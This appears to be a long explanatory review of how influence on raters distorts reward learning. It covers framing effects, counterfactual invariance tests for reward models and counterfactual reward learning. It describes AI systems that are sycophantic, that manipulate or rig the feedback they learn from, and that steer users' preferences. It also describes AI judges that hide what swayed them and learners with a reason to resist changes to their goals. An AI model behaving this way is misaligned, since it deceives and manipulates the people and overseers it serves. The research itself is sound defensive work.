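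Contrary raters move the estimate closer to 50%. If 10% of the raters always do the opposite of what the supervisor says, they account for 10 points of the 30% and 10 points of the 20%. That leaves 20% of raters who consistently choose A and 10% who consistently choose B, so two thirds of the consistent choosers prefer A, not 60%. If the company allows for any number of contrary raters, the possible share of all raters who prefer A widens from 30–80% to 10–100%. Most raters can choose one option under both frames even though most prefer the other.

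Goldin and Reck applied the method to a pension plan at a large US firm. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. After the firm began enrolling people automatically, 85.9% took part and 14.1% opted out. The consistent employees therefore made up 49.1% + 14.1% = 63.2% of the workforce, and 77.7% of them preferred to be in the plan. Based on the data alone, the share of all employees who preferred to be in the plan could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%.

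To narrow the range, the economists made further assumptions about the people who followed the default. If these employees had the same preferences as consistent colleagues of the same age, sex, race and income, about 75% of the workforce preferred to enrol. If people followed the default when they had little to gain by opting out, the estimate was 69%. The 77.7% figure was probably too high for the whole workforce, because groups with fewer consistent employees also showed less interest in the plan.

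An experimenter can learn more by changing how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, for instance by giving them more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with a hypothetical company that asks customers to share their data. Normally 40% agree if they have to opt in and 65% if they have to opt out. When the decision is easier, 45% and 50% agree. The share of consistent customers, who make the same choice either way, rises from 75% to 95%, and the share who consistently agree rises from 40% to 45%. So a quarter of the 20% who became consistent prefer to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along. In a rating task, longer deadlines might reveal the preferences of easily swayed raters, provided that the raters don't also learn something new in the extra time.

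### What the rater believes and perceives

Choices also depend on what people think they are choosing between. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI assistant did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no errors in the log cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation.

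In this model, a rater judges a log by the average value of the outcomes that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose a clean log could come from an untouched system or a concealed failure, and the rater considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that comparisons with an outcome worth 0 show that the rater values the log at 2 points. The untouched system and the concealed failure could then be worth 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. Even exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs would not determine which pair is correct.

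If a different log makes the rater 80% confident that the system is untouched, and comparisons show that this log is worth 3.2 points, only the values 4 and 0 fit both logs. Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. When the learner knows the rater's beliefs, feedback determines the values up to an added constant and a set of changes that would not affect any comparison, which they call the ambiguity. Sometimes the ambiguity leaves no real uncertainty about the values, but it can also be large enough for the learner to choose very bad actions.

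Knowing what raters believe matters when a recommendation changes their preferences by changing their beliefs. If the supervisor has convinced raters that answer A is out of date, and the company knows how strongly they believe it, the company can in principle infer how much they would value A if it were current. Asking raters what they believe, as well as which answer they prefer, would provide some of that information. A learner that wrongly assumes raters see everything will reward whatever looks good to them.

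People can also misperceive outcomes they have seen for themselves. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI system could detect such a bias by watching what a user chooses. Imagine someone who repeatedly picks one of two restaurants, each of which serves a good meal with a fixed probability μ. A good meal seems good to this person with probability u, and a bad one with probability v. The share of meals that seem good is therefore

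ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u = 0.9, v = 0.3 and the restaurants serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, the person perceives

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54.

A second, unbiased person might have two restaurants that really do serve good meals 78% and 54% of the time. Both people start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing. After the same sequence of visits and impressions, they hold the same beliefs, so each restaurant has the same probability of being chosen next by either person. The next meal is also as likely to seem good to one as to the other. Because this holds at every visit, any sequence of choices, however long, has the same probability for both people.

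Therefore, no method that uses only the choices can tell the two apart better than chance. In simulations with up to 800 choices, several classifiers were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the two apart.

The bias in this example does little damage, since the person still prefers the better restaurant. But with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the better restaurant seems good 40% of the time and the worse one 60%. The person will come to prefer the worse restaurant, and an assistant that learns only from their choices will recommend it.

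### Interventions that reveal a bias

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Someone who is sure a restaurant is good explains away a bad meal there and becomes even surer. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting beliefs, such a person has some chance of sticking with a worse option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices. We don't yet know whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone.

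An observer who can interfere with the outcomes can detect a user's bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will lose confidence in the option, while a biased one will keep choosing it. Suppose both begin as if they had seen five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user expects the option to succeed 5 times in 22, or 23% of the time. A biased user who perceived every failure as a success expects 21 in 22, or 95%. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two types as reliably as the observer wants, provided the user is confident enough at the start.

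The formula guaranteed a result within 260 rounds, but in simulations 16 were enough to separate the two types of user almost completely. When the observer had to wait for users to pick the option instead of forcing them to, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only about 10 forced failures instead of 16 because they soon switched to other options.

The same test can be useless against a fixed bias. If v = 0, bad meals never seem good, so a biased user sees the forced failures just as an unbiased one does. If v = 0.3, the biased user perceives about three in ten of the forced failures as successes. This breaks the equivalence, but the theorem does not give the number of failures an observer would need.

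Even 16 failures in a row would drive most real users away. Biechy and colleagues say developers should never fabricate outcomes, and that tests on people need consent, low stakes and evidence participants can check. Their simulated users also follow a simple rule, while real people get bored, change their goals or stop trusting the system.

These theorems concern a bias in the user, so they apply to a teacher's influence only by analogy. A supervisor whose recommendation always shifts choices by the same amount resembles the fixed bias, because the resulting labels look like those of raters with a different taste. To tell the possibilities apart, the company needs an intervention to which they would respond differently, such as correcting a false belief or switching to an anonymous form. Neither requires deceiving anyone. (Developers can also intervene on a trained reward model, by changing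 a recommendation in its input and checking whether the score moves.)

### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the company could not deduce what its raters want even if it knew what each of them would choose in every possible situation. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

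Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A rater who always picks A may want A and choose well, want B and always choose wrongly, or want nothing in particular and pick A out of habit. More observations can't rule any of these out, because all three lead to the same choices.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so "wants A and chooses well" is about as simple as "wants B and chooses badly". One of the simplest explanations is that people want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is much longer, so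 a preference for simplicity would count against it.

The observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that behaviour alone cannot establish. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people usually choose the option they prefer. Goldin and Reck make another such assumption when they treat consistent choices as preferences. A randomised experiment can show what raters would choose without the recommendation, however irrational they are, but inferring what they want from those choices always requires a normative assumption.

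Knowing how a person reached a decision can help recover their preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want either to win money or to flatter him by letting him win. She calls his bet. If she based the decision on the strength of her cards, she probably wants the money. If she based it on Bob's confident manner, and concluded that he would win, she probably wants to flatter him. But this inference works only if the observer correctly understands what each part of her reasoning refers to, which requires further assumptions.

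An appendix applies the same framework to manipulation. A system can leave a person alone or push them into pursuing a different goal. After the push, the person may be rational and now want something new, or they may want what they always wanted and have been overridden by the system. Their behaviour fits both explanations. The same is true of raters who switch to B after the supervisor's recommendation, and a complete record of their behaviour before and after it would not show which explanation is right.

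Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting an action as an override if it leads people to behave in ways that score badly under their own reward function. Applying this test requires knowing the reward function. The test also has no natural baseline, because a system that fails to make an imperfect person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. A system that maximised people's reward functions would then have an incentive to take control of anyone who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, which is what most people would want to protect in such a case.

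## How does a counterfactual invariance test work?

In a counterfactual invariance test, the developer changes one factor in a trained reward model's input, keeps everything the factor does not affect the same, and checks whether the output changes. For example, the developer can give the model the same question with and without a supervisor's recommendation. A human rater can't be tested this way because they would have already seen the question the second time, whereas the model keeps no memory of earlier questions.

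Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property for any predictor f. Let W be a factor that should not matter, such as who recommends an answer, in what tone, or which answer comes first. X(w) is the input as it would have been with W set to w. Then f is counterfactually invariant to W if

f(X(w)) = f(X(w′)) for every w and w′.

The equality has to hold in each case, not just on average. If a recommendation raises half of a model's scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average does not change, but the model is not invariant.

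### The model's score and the teacher's answer

A reward model's score can be invariant even when the teacher's answer is not. In the tax example, the supervisor's recommendation cut the share of raters choosing A from 60% to 30%, so their answers are not invariant. If the recommendation is not an input to the reward model, the score cannot depend on it, and the model passes the test automatically. But the model was still trained on the mixed labels, and its gap of −0.20 is partly due to the supervisor's recommendation.

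When the teacher is an AI judge, developers can test it directly. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) varied only the stated origin of the answers. Swapping the tags "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often judges chose the first one by up to 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points for "human" and "unknown". In the expert comparison, the judges never mentioned the tags in their written justifications, so developers can't rely on those justifications to reveal the tags' influence.

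In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges assessed the work of AI agents after reading a claim about its quality. Their verdicts shifted far more when they were told that a certain problem was present than when they were told to check for it. The effect was largest when the claim was attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge.

### The test step by step

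Suppose the company includes the raters' full instructions, with any recommendation, in the reward model's prompt. It can then test the model in five steps.

The first step is to define the factor precisely. Adding "The supervisor recommends B" changes several things at once, because the prompt gets longer, mentions B, says that B is better and attributes that claim to someone with authority. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) controls for this with a filler text of similar length and a condition in which the source supports the correct answer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) separates the effect of an anonymous disagreement from the extra effect of calling the dissenter an expert. The company could therefore write four versions of the prompt: one with no addition, one with a filler sentence, one with an anonymous recommendation of B and one with the supervisor's recommendation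 of B. It could also vary the supervisor's seniority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) kept the question and the suggested wrong answer fixed, and found that models complied more as the claimed authority rose.

Next, for each of many questions, the test builds matched pairs by combining each version of the prompt with the same two answers. Order is the easiest factor to test, since swapping two answers doesn't change their wording. Tone is harder, because changing an answer's tone means rewriting it.

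The third step is to check that the content has not changed. This is simple if only the prompt differs. For rewritten answers, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic checks that reject a rewrite if its word overlap with the original is below 55%. The threshold is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, where the rewrite must also keep every number. These checks catch careless edits but would miss a deleted "not", so someone who knows the subject should also read a sample.

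The company then measures how far the gap between the answers moves:

Δ = [r(A, w) − r(B, w)] − [r(A, w′) − r(B, w′)].

The test uses the gap between the two responses' scores because raw scores under different prompts have no common scale. For instance, the model might give A 2.41 and B 2.00 under the neutral prompt, but 5.15 and 6.00 after the recommendation. A's score more than doubles, but A goes from leading by 0.41 to trailing by 0.85, so the gap moves by about 1.25 and the model's preference flips.

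Demir, Shen and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, 2026) found both harmless and harmful score shifts in a widely used reward model. They scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. Scores were about 0.24 higher under the white or male version. This constant shift does not affect training that compares responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored higher under the version of the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, and this does affect training.

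The company should count flips as well as measure the shift, because a gap that falls from 3 to 1.75 still favours A, while a shift of 0.1 can reverse a near-tie. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on answers from an online legal advice forum. Given two copies of the same answer, one beginning with "I am a woman" and the other with "I am a man", the model chose the first about 90% of the time. When the better of two different answers began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman", accuracy fell by only about 9 percentage points, from 79%.

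Finally, the company compares the result with a tolerance, which it should set before seeing any results. It can base the tolerance on the largest change it would accept in the finished chatbot's behavior. With the β of 4 assumed earlier, a shift of Δ multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving A by e^(4Δ). If the company will accept a rise in the probability of A from 50% to 60% but no more, the tolerance is about 0.1. The measured shift of 1.25 is more than twelve times that and multiplies the odds by about 150. The shift caused by the filler sentence shows how much movement any extra text produces.

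The tolerance should apply to the absolute size of each shift, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged. In the race comparison by Demir and colleagues, the average shift was 0.24, but the average absolute shift was 0.51.

### Passing the test with the wrong preference

Now suppose the company tests five reward models for the tax example.

| Reward model | Gap, neutral prompt | Gap after recommendation | Result |
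|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the recommendation and fits both groups of labels | +0.41 | −0.85 | Fails |
| Fits both groups but must ignore the recommendation | −0.20 | −0.20 | Passes |
| Learned only from raters who heard the recommendation | −0.85 | −0.85 | Passes |
| Gives every answer the same score | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Learned only from neutral labels | +0.41 | +0.41 | Passes |

Four models pass, but only the last has learned the neutral preference. The second has averaged the two groups, and the third has learned the supervisor's view completely. The model that fails does give the right answer under the neutral prompt, where its gap is +0.41. Forcing it to be invariant would turn it into the second model and lose that answer.

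The test therefore shows whether the recommendation changes the model's output, not whether it shaped what the model learned. If every label came from a rater who had heard the supervisor's recommendation, no test of the model alone could reveal that influence on training. The company would need some neutral labels, or the further assumptions that make the baseline preference identifiable.

### Looking for invariance in ordinary data

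A company often has only a log of texts, labels and recommendations, with no way to build matched pairs. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model produces a statistical pattern in such data, but the pattern depends on the causal graph.

The text influences the label in some data, while the label influences the text in other data. When a rater reads two answers and then chooses one, the text influences the label. If a company instead asks writers for one good answer and one bad one, the label comes first and influences the text. W and the label may also be correlated without either causing the other, because a common cause affects both or because someone selected the examples according to both.

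| How the data arose | What must hold for an invariant model |
|---|---|
| The label influences the text | Among examples with the same label, scores are independent of W |
| The text influences the label, possibly with a common cause of W and the label, but without selection | Scores are independent of W overall |
| The text influences the label, possibly with selection but without a common cause, and the link between W and the label is purely spurious | Among examples with the same label, scores are independent of W |

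"Purely spurious" means that, once we know W and the part of the text that W does not affect, the rest of the text doesn't help predict the label.

The tax example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the brief answer is accurate in half of the comparisons, and a coin toss decides whether the supervisor recommends the long one. Without the recommendation, raters choose the brief answer 80% of the time if it is accurate and 40% if it is not. The recommendation lowers these figures to 50% and 10%. Overall, raters again choose the brief answer 60% of the time without the recommendation and 30% with it.

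Consider a model that scores the brief answer only on accuracy, which makes it invariant. Its scores have the same distribution with and without the recommendation, because half of the brief answers are accurate either way. It therefore passes the overall test, which is the right one here. (The recommendation acts on the label directly, an arrow that Veitch and colleagues leave out, but the coin toss still makes it independent of accuracy.)

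However, when raters chose the brief answer, it was accurate in 67% of comparisons without the recommendation and 83% with it, because an answer has to be better for raters to choose it against the supervisor's advice. A developer who compared scores within each label would wrongly conclude that the model responds to the recommendation.

The opposite mistake is possible when the label comes first. Suppose writers produce 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and a supervisor's favourite phrase appears in 70 of the good answers but only 30 of the bad ones. A model that scores only quality will give answers with the phrase higher scores on average, so it fails the overall test but passes the test within each label. Training it to pass the overall test would make it discard information about quality.

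Some data satisfy neither condition. If a manager in the tax example discards half of the labels that go against the supervisor's recommendation, the brief answer is accurate in only 44% of the remaining briefed comparisons, compared with 50% of the neutral ones. The invariant model then fails both overall and within labels.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker, linked to the review's rating, to common words such as "the". The rating influences the text, so the within-label condition is the right one. They then changed the marker and measured the share of predictions that flipped. Training with a penalty for violating the within-label condition reduced this share to 1.4%. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, with lower accuracy. In another experiment, with real differences in sentiment, the wrong penalty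 made a model more sensitive to changes in the text than no penalty.

Satisfying even the right independence condition does not guarantee invariance. The condition concerns the distribution of scores, so changes to individual scores can cancel out. The data may also lack some values of W, such as a recommendation from the chief executive. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) describes these independence conditions as one of the only testable consequences of invariance, so a developer without matched pairs has few alternatives to testing them.

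### Training reward models to be invariant

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply these conditions to reward models. They add a term to the usual training loss that penalizes differences between the scores of answers with different values of W. One version of the penalty compares all answers, and the other compares chosen and rejected answers separately.

Their test of sycophancy resembles the problem of a teacher's influence. The prompts included a user's tentative but correct answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen reply 80% of the time and to the rejected reply otherwise. They then trained chatbots with the resulting reward models and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 93% of prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 63%, and the separate penalty reduced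 it to 20%. This fits the theory because the label influenced the text in this test. The researchers had decided which reply was better before they added the phrase.

But the separate penalty can reduce accuracy. On film reviews, the average accuracy of classifying sentiment was about 59% with the separate penalty, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% with the overall penalty. On restaurant reviews, the separate penalty achieved at least 97%. A reviewer's opinion influences what the review says, so in theory the separate penalty would seem to be the better choice for film reviews too. Developers therefore need to check accuracy even when they think they know the graph.

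DynaCF instead gives less weight to labels that seem to depend on superficial features. Before training begins, it rewrites the chosen answers to remove features such as extra length or headings. During training, it repeatedly measures how much swapping in a rewrite changes the current model's gap. The sensitivity s of a label is the average size of the change plus a penalty for flips, and its weight is

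max(0.1, 1 − s).

In the tax example, the feature to remove could be the recommendation. Removing it would change the gap by 1.25, so the weight of a briefed label would fall to 0.1. A neutral label has no recommendation to remove, so it would keep a weight of 1. The weighted share choosing A would then be (0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30) / 1.1 = 57%, close to the neutral 60%. This works only if the data show who heard the recommendation and the model receives that information as input.

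Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. When they measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model did worse than with ordinary training, probably because it had not yet learned the shortcuts it would later rely on. Using the rewritten answers as extra training examples helped less than using them only to set the weights. The method never rewrites rejected answers, so it can miss shortcuts that affect how the model scores them.

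Another approach is to ask people why they chose an answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that does this, and tests it on simulated robot arms. In each task, the robot should handle the larger of two cubes, but the larger cube always has the same colour in training. An ordinary reward model can therefore learn to reward the colour.

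ReCouPLe represents the robot's behaviour and the stated reason, "the cube is larger", as vectors. It splits the behaviour vector into a part that points in the same direction as the reason vector and a part at right angles to it. Training then encourages the model to predict the preference from the first part. After the researchers swapped the colours in a version with two tasks, accuracy on picking up the right cube was 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

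The method assumes that these reasons, which the researchers generated automatically, are reliable. That assumption is weakest when a teacher's influence is the problem. Someone who chooses B to please a supervisor is more likely to write "B is more thorough" than "my supervisor likes B", and the method would then teach the model to value thoroughness.

Most of this research concerns superficial features of the answers, not a teacher's influence. DynaCF targets length, formatting, verbosity and tone, and ReCouPLe's tests use colours. The closest common target is sycophancy, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests for alongside length. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as assigning rewards at random, when agreement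 with the user no longer indicated correctness. The influence in these tests is visible in the text, so a developer can apply the same methods to a supervisor's spoken remark only after recording who heard it.

### Rewrites that change too much

Tests of tone, length or sycophancy usually rely on a language model to rewrite answers, and the model often changes more than the developer requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with film reviews. They tested whether a reward model's score depended on a review starting with a vowel, which should not matter, and deliberately added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

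Their solution is to rewrite the review again so that it starts with a vowel, and to compare the two rewrites:

effect = R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite).

The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. The unwanted change cancels out because both rewrites have correct spelling. Across the whole dataset, the estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

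Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. Rewriting an answer's tone could easily violate the first assumption. Making a confident answer tentative may add exceptions, and making it confident again may not remove them. The two versions would then differ in content as well as tone.

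Comparing answers without rewriting them can be misleading. When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, simply comparing longer and shorter answers gave much larger effects of length than their rewriting method did. They suggest that the apparent bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

Training on rewritten answers has the same problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs that differ in one quality that should matter, but notes that the rewrite may also change features that should not matter. It therefore adds pairs in which neither answer is relevant to the question and labels them as ties. If the model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties train it not to reward them when the content is irrelevant.

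### Factors that should matter

W can also contain information the model should use. For example, a supervisor may recommend B because the tax rule in A changed last year. A model invariant to the whole recommendation would ignore this correction. The company can avoid this by varying the fact and the speaker separately. The gap should stay the same if the company changes only who states the fact, but it may move if the company removes the fact and keeps the speaker.

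Even the speaker's identity can be informative. If neither the rater nor the model can check the tax rule, a tax specialist's word is better evidence than a stranger's, so some difference in scores would be reasonable. The test measures the difference, but the company still has to decide how much of it is legitimate.

Strict invariance can also make a model ignore useful parts of an answer. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether shoppers will find a review helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful, but a model that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use any detail that resulted from it.

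Demir and colleagues decided in advance which cases call for invariance. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and sorted them into three groups. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the answers should be equivalent. In 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, they should differ. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, equivalent and different answers were both acceptable. An AI model sorted the pairs using a policy developed with domain experts, and the researchers acknowledge that people could dispute its judgements.

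They then trained a chatbot with several methods that encourage equivalent answers. When they applied these methods only to the first group while training on all three, answer quality in the second group did not suffer. All the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. One method did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse when the chatbot wrote full answers, so a company should test the chatbot's full answers as well as the reward model's scores.

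Their starting model was already close to invariant but unhelpful. In an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, too strong a penalty made a model give the same prediction for every input, like the reward model in the tax example that scores every answer equally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect doctors and patients to want different levels of detail in medical explanations, but a less extreme model might give both groups the same explanation because it ignores who is asking. To detect this, the company can check how well the model predicts new neutral choices for each group it is meant to serve, testing each group separately.

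## Can a learner use the feedback that would have been given without the influence?

A reward model can pass an invariance test even if every label in its training data came from influenced raters. Counterfactual reward learning addresses this problem earlier by changing the learner's goal. The learner pursues what people would have asked for at a stated baseline, and treats the feedback it actually receives only as evidence about that.

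In the tax example, the simplest version keeps some raters away from the supervisor and trains only on their labels, which gives the neutral gap of +0.41. A learner that influences everyone it questions has no such group, so it has to infer what people would have said without its influence.

### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function that someone writes down and puts in an envelope. If developers tell a machine to maximise a reward function that someone wrote an hour ago, the machine can't affect its goal, because the function is already written. If they tell it to maximise one that someone will write an hour from now, it can write the function itself.

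Now suppose they tell it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still put its own message in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because it learns nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

To generalise this, the developer chooses a default policy π, a fixed way of acting that stands in for "not switched on". Any learning process ρ, which assigns probabilities to reward functions R after a complete history h, then yields a new rule for each environment μ:

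P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The sum runs over every history that the default policy could produce in that environment. Each term multiplies the probabilities that the original process would have given to the reward functions by the probability of that history.

The result is uninfluenceable because the learner's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side. Once the developer has fixed π and ρ, only the environment determines the goal. The construction works for any learning process, no matter how riggable it was.

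In the career example, suppose the default is to ask the mother. If she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the right career is banking, whichever parent the child actually asks. Suppose the child considers all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely, then asks the father and hears "doctor". The mother is still equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child has learned nothing about which career is right.

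The method can fail if the default policy is poor. If the default policy asks nobody, the goal stays evenly split between the careers in every world, and no later conversation can settle it. A default that asks a leading question builds the bias into the goal, even though it is no easier for the learner to influence than one that asks a fair question. If the company's default included the supervisor's recommendation, the learner would aim for the gap of −0.85.

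### Two learners on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction with a simulated robot on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one square north of the robot, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The robot earns 10 for reaching the money if banking is the right career, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if medicine is. It loses 0.1 each turn.

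The standard learner counts each career as half right until it reaches a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual learner has a default policy of walking to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained each design 1,000 times and scored both by the mother's answer.

| What the robot believes at the start | What the standard learner does | Standard learner's true score | Counterfactual learner's score |
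|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner can already predict the mother's answer, but its rule counts only answers it has heard. It therefore takes five turns to walk to her and then to the money, while the counterfactual learner reaches the money in one.

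In the second row, either answer would commit the standard learner to a reward of 1. If it stays undecided, it can count half of the 10 for the money. It therefore avoids both parents and calculates its score as 4.9, although its true score is −0.1.

In the third row, the standard learner asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to score 5.2. It does when the parents agree, but when they disagree it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. The counterfactual learner makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

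This last comparison favors the counterfactual learner, because the experiment uses the mother's answer both as the default and as the standard of correctness. With the father as the default, the standard learner would have scored 5.2 in the third row, the same as the counterfactual learner. The standard learner's failures in the first two rows are more convincing. Walking to the mother for an answer it already knows reduces the robot's reward by 0.4 under either reward function, and when both parents would say "doctor", taking the money is wrong whichever parent the developers trust.

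### The twin network

Everitt and colleagues express the same idea as a twin network, a causal diagram that contains most variables twice. One copy represents what happens when the learner acts. The other represents what would have happened if a safe policy had chosen the actions. The learner maximises

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ̃_t),

where S_t is the actual state of the world at time t, and Θ̃_t is the reward function that people would have given the learner by then under the safe policy. The goal comes from one copy and the results from the other.

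No path leads from the learner's actions to Θ̃_t. Real feedback still helps the learner estimate Θ̃_t, so under assumptions like those for direct learning, the learner's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the counterfactual feedback. In the world of rocks and diamonds, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. A robot that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that under that policy it would have ended up with a reward for diamonds, and it pursues that reward.

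Direct learning relies on developers to specify how feedback depends on what people want. This learner can instead estimate from experience how people respond, as long as the same stable causes operate in the actual and counterfactual worlds. That condition is hard to meet when the teacher is human, because people's answers depend on moods, conversations and memories that aren't logged.

The method can also make a learner ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made that correction under the safe policy. For example, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update, but nobody would have had a reason to withdraw a harmless default, so a counterfactual learner might disregard the withdrawal. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the learner ignore future changes to its learning process when it plans, so that it has no reason to resist people replacing that process with one that keeps the current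 reward function.

### Estimating how preferences would have moved

The robot on the grid knew what each parent would say in each possible world, but a recommender doesn't know this about its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to provide this knowledge by training a preference-dynamics model, which predicts how people's preferences change in response to what they see.

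Their method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t, and an item as a list x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the engagement x · u_t, which is high when the item suits the user. A choice model similar to Bradley-Terry, but for more than two options, then gives the probability of each choice.

A neural network estimates the user's current preferences from their history, and the choice model converts this estimate into a predicted choice. Training compares the prediction with the real choice, so the network can learn without anyone observing the preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate a user. They let the recommender select items, then sample the simulated user's choice, add it to the history and repeat.

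A forecast that starts today leaves out the effects earlier recommenders have already had on people. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

They judge the changes by comparing them with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be particularly harmful. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, defined as what would happen if a recommender selected items at random. Ideally they would know how a person's preferences would develop if that person could survey all the available content and choose freely. Random selection is a practical substitute that at least stops the recommender from steering the user.

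The distance between the actual and safe shifts is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe].

x_t is the item the user chooses under the recommender being tested, u_t is what the user likes by then, and u_t^safe is what the user would have liked at the baseline. The distance is large when the user enjoys items they would not otherwise have enjoyed.

For example, suppose a user's interests in politics and sport are now 0.8 and 0.6, but would have been 0.6 and 0.8 at the baseline. Choosing a purely political item adds 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to D, and choosing a purely sporting item subtracts 0.2. Choosing an item that covers both subjects equally adds nothing, even though the user's tastes have changed. So D is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and whether it reflects a shift in tastes depends on which items are chosen.

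The recommender then maximises engagement minus a penalty for each kind of shift:

Σ_t E[x_t · u_t] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(natural).

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Each D already contains the engagement term, so the expression is a weighted sum of three scores, which measure how engaging the same items are under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

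### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's hidden preferences. These users gradually adopted whatever tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Their choices were also more predictable when their tastes fell in either of two regions, which allowed higher engagement. With random recommendations, people drifted towards one region. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed them towards the other, where engagement could be higher still.

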